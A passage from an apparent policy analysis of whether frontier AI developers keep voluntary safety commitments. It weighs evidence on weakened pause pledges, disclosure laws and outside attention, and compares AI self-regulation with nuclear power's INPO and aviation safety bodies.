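| Outside attention raises compliance | Borne out for publishing documents; untested for costly restraint | Several companies published frameworks just before the Paris summit |
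| A duty to disclose makes promises thinner | Borne out at Anthropic, contradicted at Meta | Anthropic wrote a thinner document for California's law; Meta added 57 commitments |

These results deserve less weight than forecasts made beforehand, because someone who already knows what happened can easily choose predictions that fit. At least one such forecast exists. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who wrote in July 2024 that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't tolerate promises that interfered with profits. They were right about Anthropic's pause commitment, though "easily" seems too strong for a change that staff discussed for more than a year. Their forecast was less accurate for OpenAI, which held back work on Astra when its own framework required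 it.

Hermle and Leicht could reach their forecast from the economics of AI without relying on climate pledges. The climate record mostly adds detail, such as companies' tendency to say less about bad news, and a reminder that companies keep many of their promises.

The evidence that developers weaken a commitment when it is about to constrain them comes from a few prominent cases. Developers also weakened many commitments that weren't about to constrain them, such as Microsoft's schedule for discussing improvements. A proper test would check whether developers weakened commitments more often when they were close to being triggered than when they weren't, but nobody has done this yet.

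The difference in how developers announce changes is better supported, because it appears in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of what changed. Zhu also found that developers were especially likely to leave out removed commitments, failing to mention 23 of 31 on the strict reading. A standard statistical test suggests that a gap as large as the one between weakenings and strengthenings would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, but that overstates the certainty because changes in the same revision aren't independent. On the lenient reading, the gap nearly disappears.

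On promises that depend on rivals, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports on the AI Safety Index, in which seven outside reviewers grade nine developers for the Future of Life Institute, a group that has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at dangerous thresholds. The published frameworks of all four companies show changes of this kind between April 2025 and April 2026, so the finding does not rest only on the judgment of the reviewers, several of whom share the institute's view.

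These changes don't show that one developer's retreat caused the next. All four companies were building much more capable models that year, so each may have found its own promises inconvenient at about the same time. The companies' statements do suggest that rivals mattered. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both doubted that any company could slow down alone without regulators' help.

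Anthropic's Roadmap so far provides no evidence that goals with near deadlines are met more reliably than those with distant ones. Of the seven goals closed by October, Anthropic met the one with the latest deadline almost three months early and postponed one that was due within three months. But all seven were due within a year, which is too narrow a range to test the prediction.

Attention seems to help most when outsiders can see whether a company has kept its promises. In Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, the six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. They are among the most closely watched AI companies, but they are also among the richest, and may score higher because they have more staff to document their work. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, so companies that disclosed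 little faced no official follow-up.

The Safety Index is a smaller example. Companies showed little interest early on, but five of the nine developers answered its latest survey. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was influencing discussions inside the companies. He has an interest in believing this, and answering a questionnaire is much easier than delaying a model.

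The effect of disclosure laws is the least settled. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. The law therefore doesn't enforce Anthropic's most detailed promises. Three earlier versions of the compliance document are no longer on the company's portal, so, as Zhu points out, readers can't check Anthropic's list of changes. Yet Meta more than doubled the number of commitments in its framework after the same law took effect. A company's lawyers may advise it to promise less, but evidently companies don't always follow that advice.

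A new pledge could test some of this. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 30 September 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which centres on independent audits and internal controls. If the climate record is a good guide, most of them will hire auditors and publish something about it, but the promises will be more likely to slip where an auditor's finding would delay a release.

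### Nuclear power and aviation

Climate pledges are only one kind of self-regulation, and not the most successful. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) studies aviation and nuclear power, where groups of companies have been key to improving safety, and concludes that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in governing AI too.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls INPO an unusually effective case of self-regulation. INPO works closely with the industry's mutual insurer and with the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It once got a plant owner's two top executives fired by leaking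 damning information to the commission.

Nuclear operators also have a financial reason to care about one another's safety. Reddy explains that under a US law, the Price-Anderson Act, every operator has to contribute if a major accident anywhere costs more than private insurance covers. If an accident left $5 billion to pay and there were 50 contributors, each would owe $100 million, even if the mistake was another operator's. Each therefore has good reason to want the others inspected. AI developers have no such arrangement. A rival's accident may damage the whole industry's reputation, but it may also bring them the rival's customers.

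Insurance alone wasn't enough, since operators already had liability cover at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. The regulator seems to have mattered more. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) compares INPO with Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's voluntary programme, which is generally considered less successful. One likely reason is that a government regulator could monitor INPO's programme and impose meaningful penalties, while Responsible Care had no similar arrangement.

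Aviation took a slower route. According to Wildeford, airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily through their associations, and these later became the basis of federal regulations. Airlines also learned to pool information. Gizmodo contrasts the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, through which the industry works on safety together, with AI companies, which mostly work separately and react to mistakes after they happen. Airlines had decades to do this and could learn from even terrible crashes, but AI developers may not have as long.

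Neither industry is a perfect model for AI. A nuclear operator gains little when a competitor's plant closes for inspection, but an AI developer may gain customers and a technical lead when a rival pauses. RAND, which studied seven American security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, doubts that self-regulation will be enough to secure AI under this kind of competition. It also warns that overly strict government rules could hold back innovation and keep out small companies.

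Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have begun to discuss something similar, an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms.

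Such a body could decide, instead of the developer, whether a model has crossed a threshold, which would deal with the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think. It would do less to fix weak rules. Gallagher points out that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably pass the company, because the framework requires so little. In financial auditing, an independent board supervised by a federal regulator writes the accounting rules, so companies don't set the rules they are audited against.
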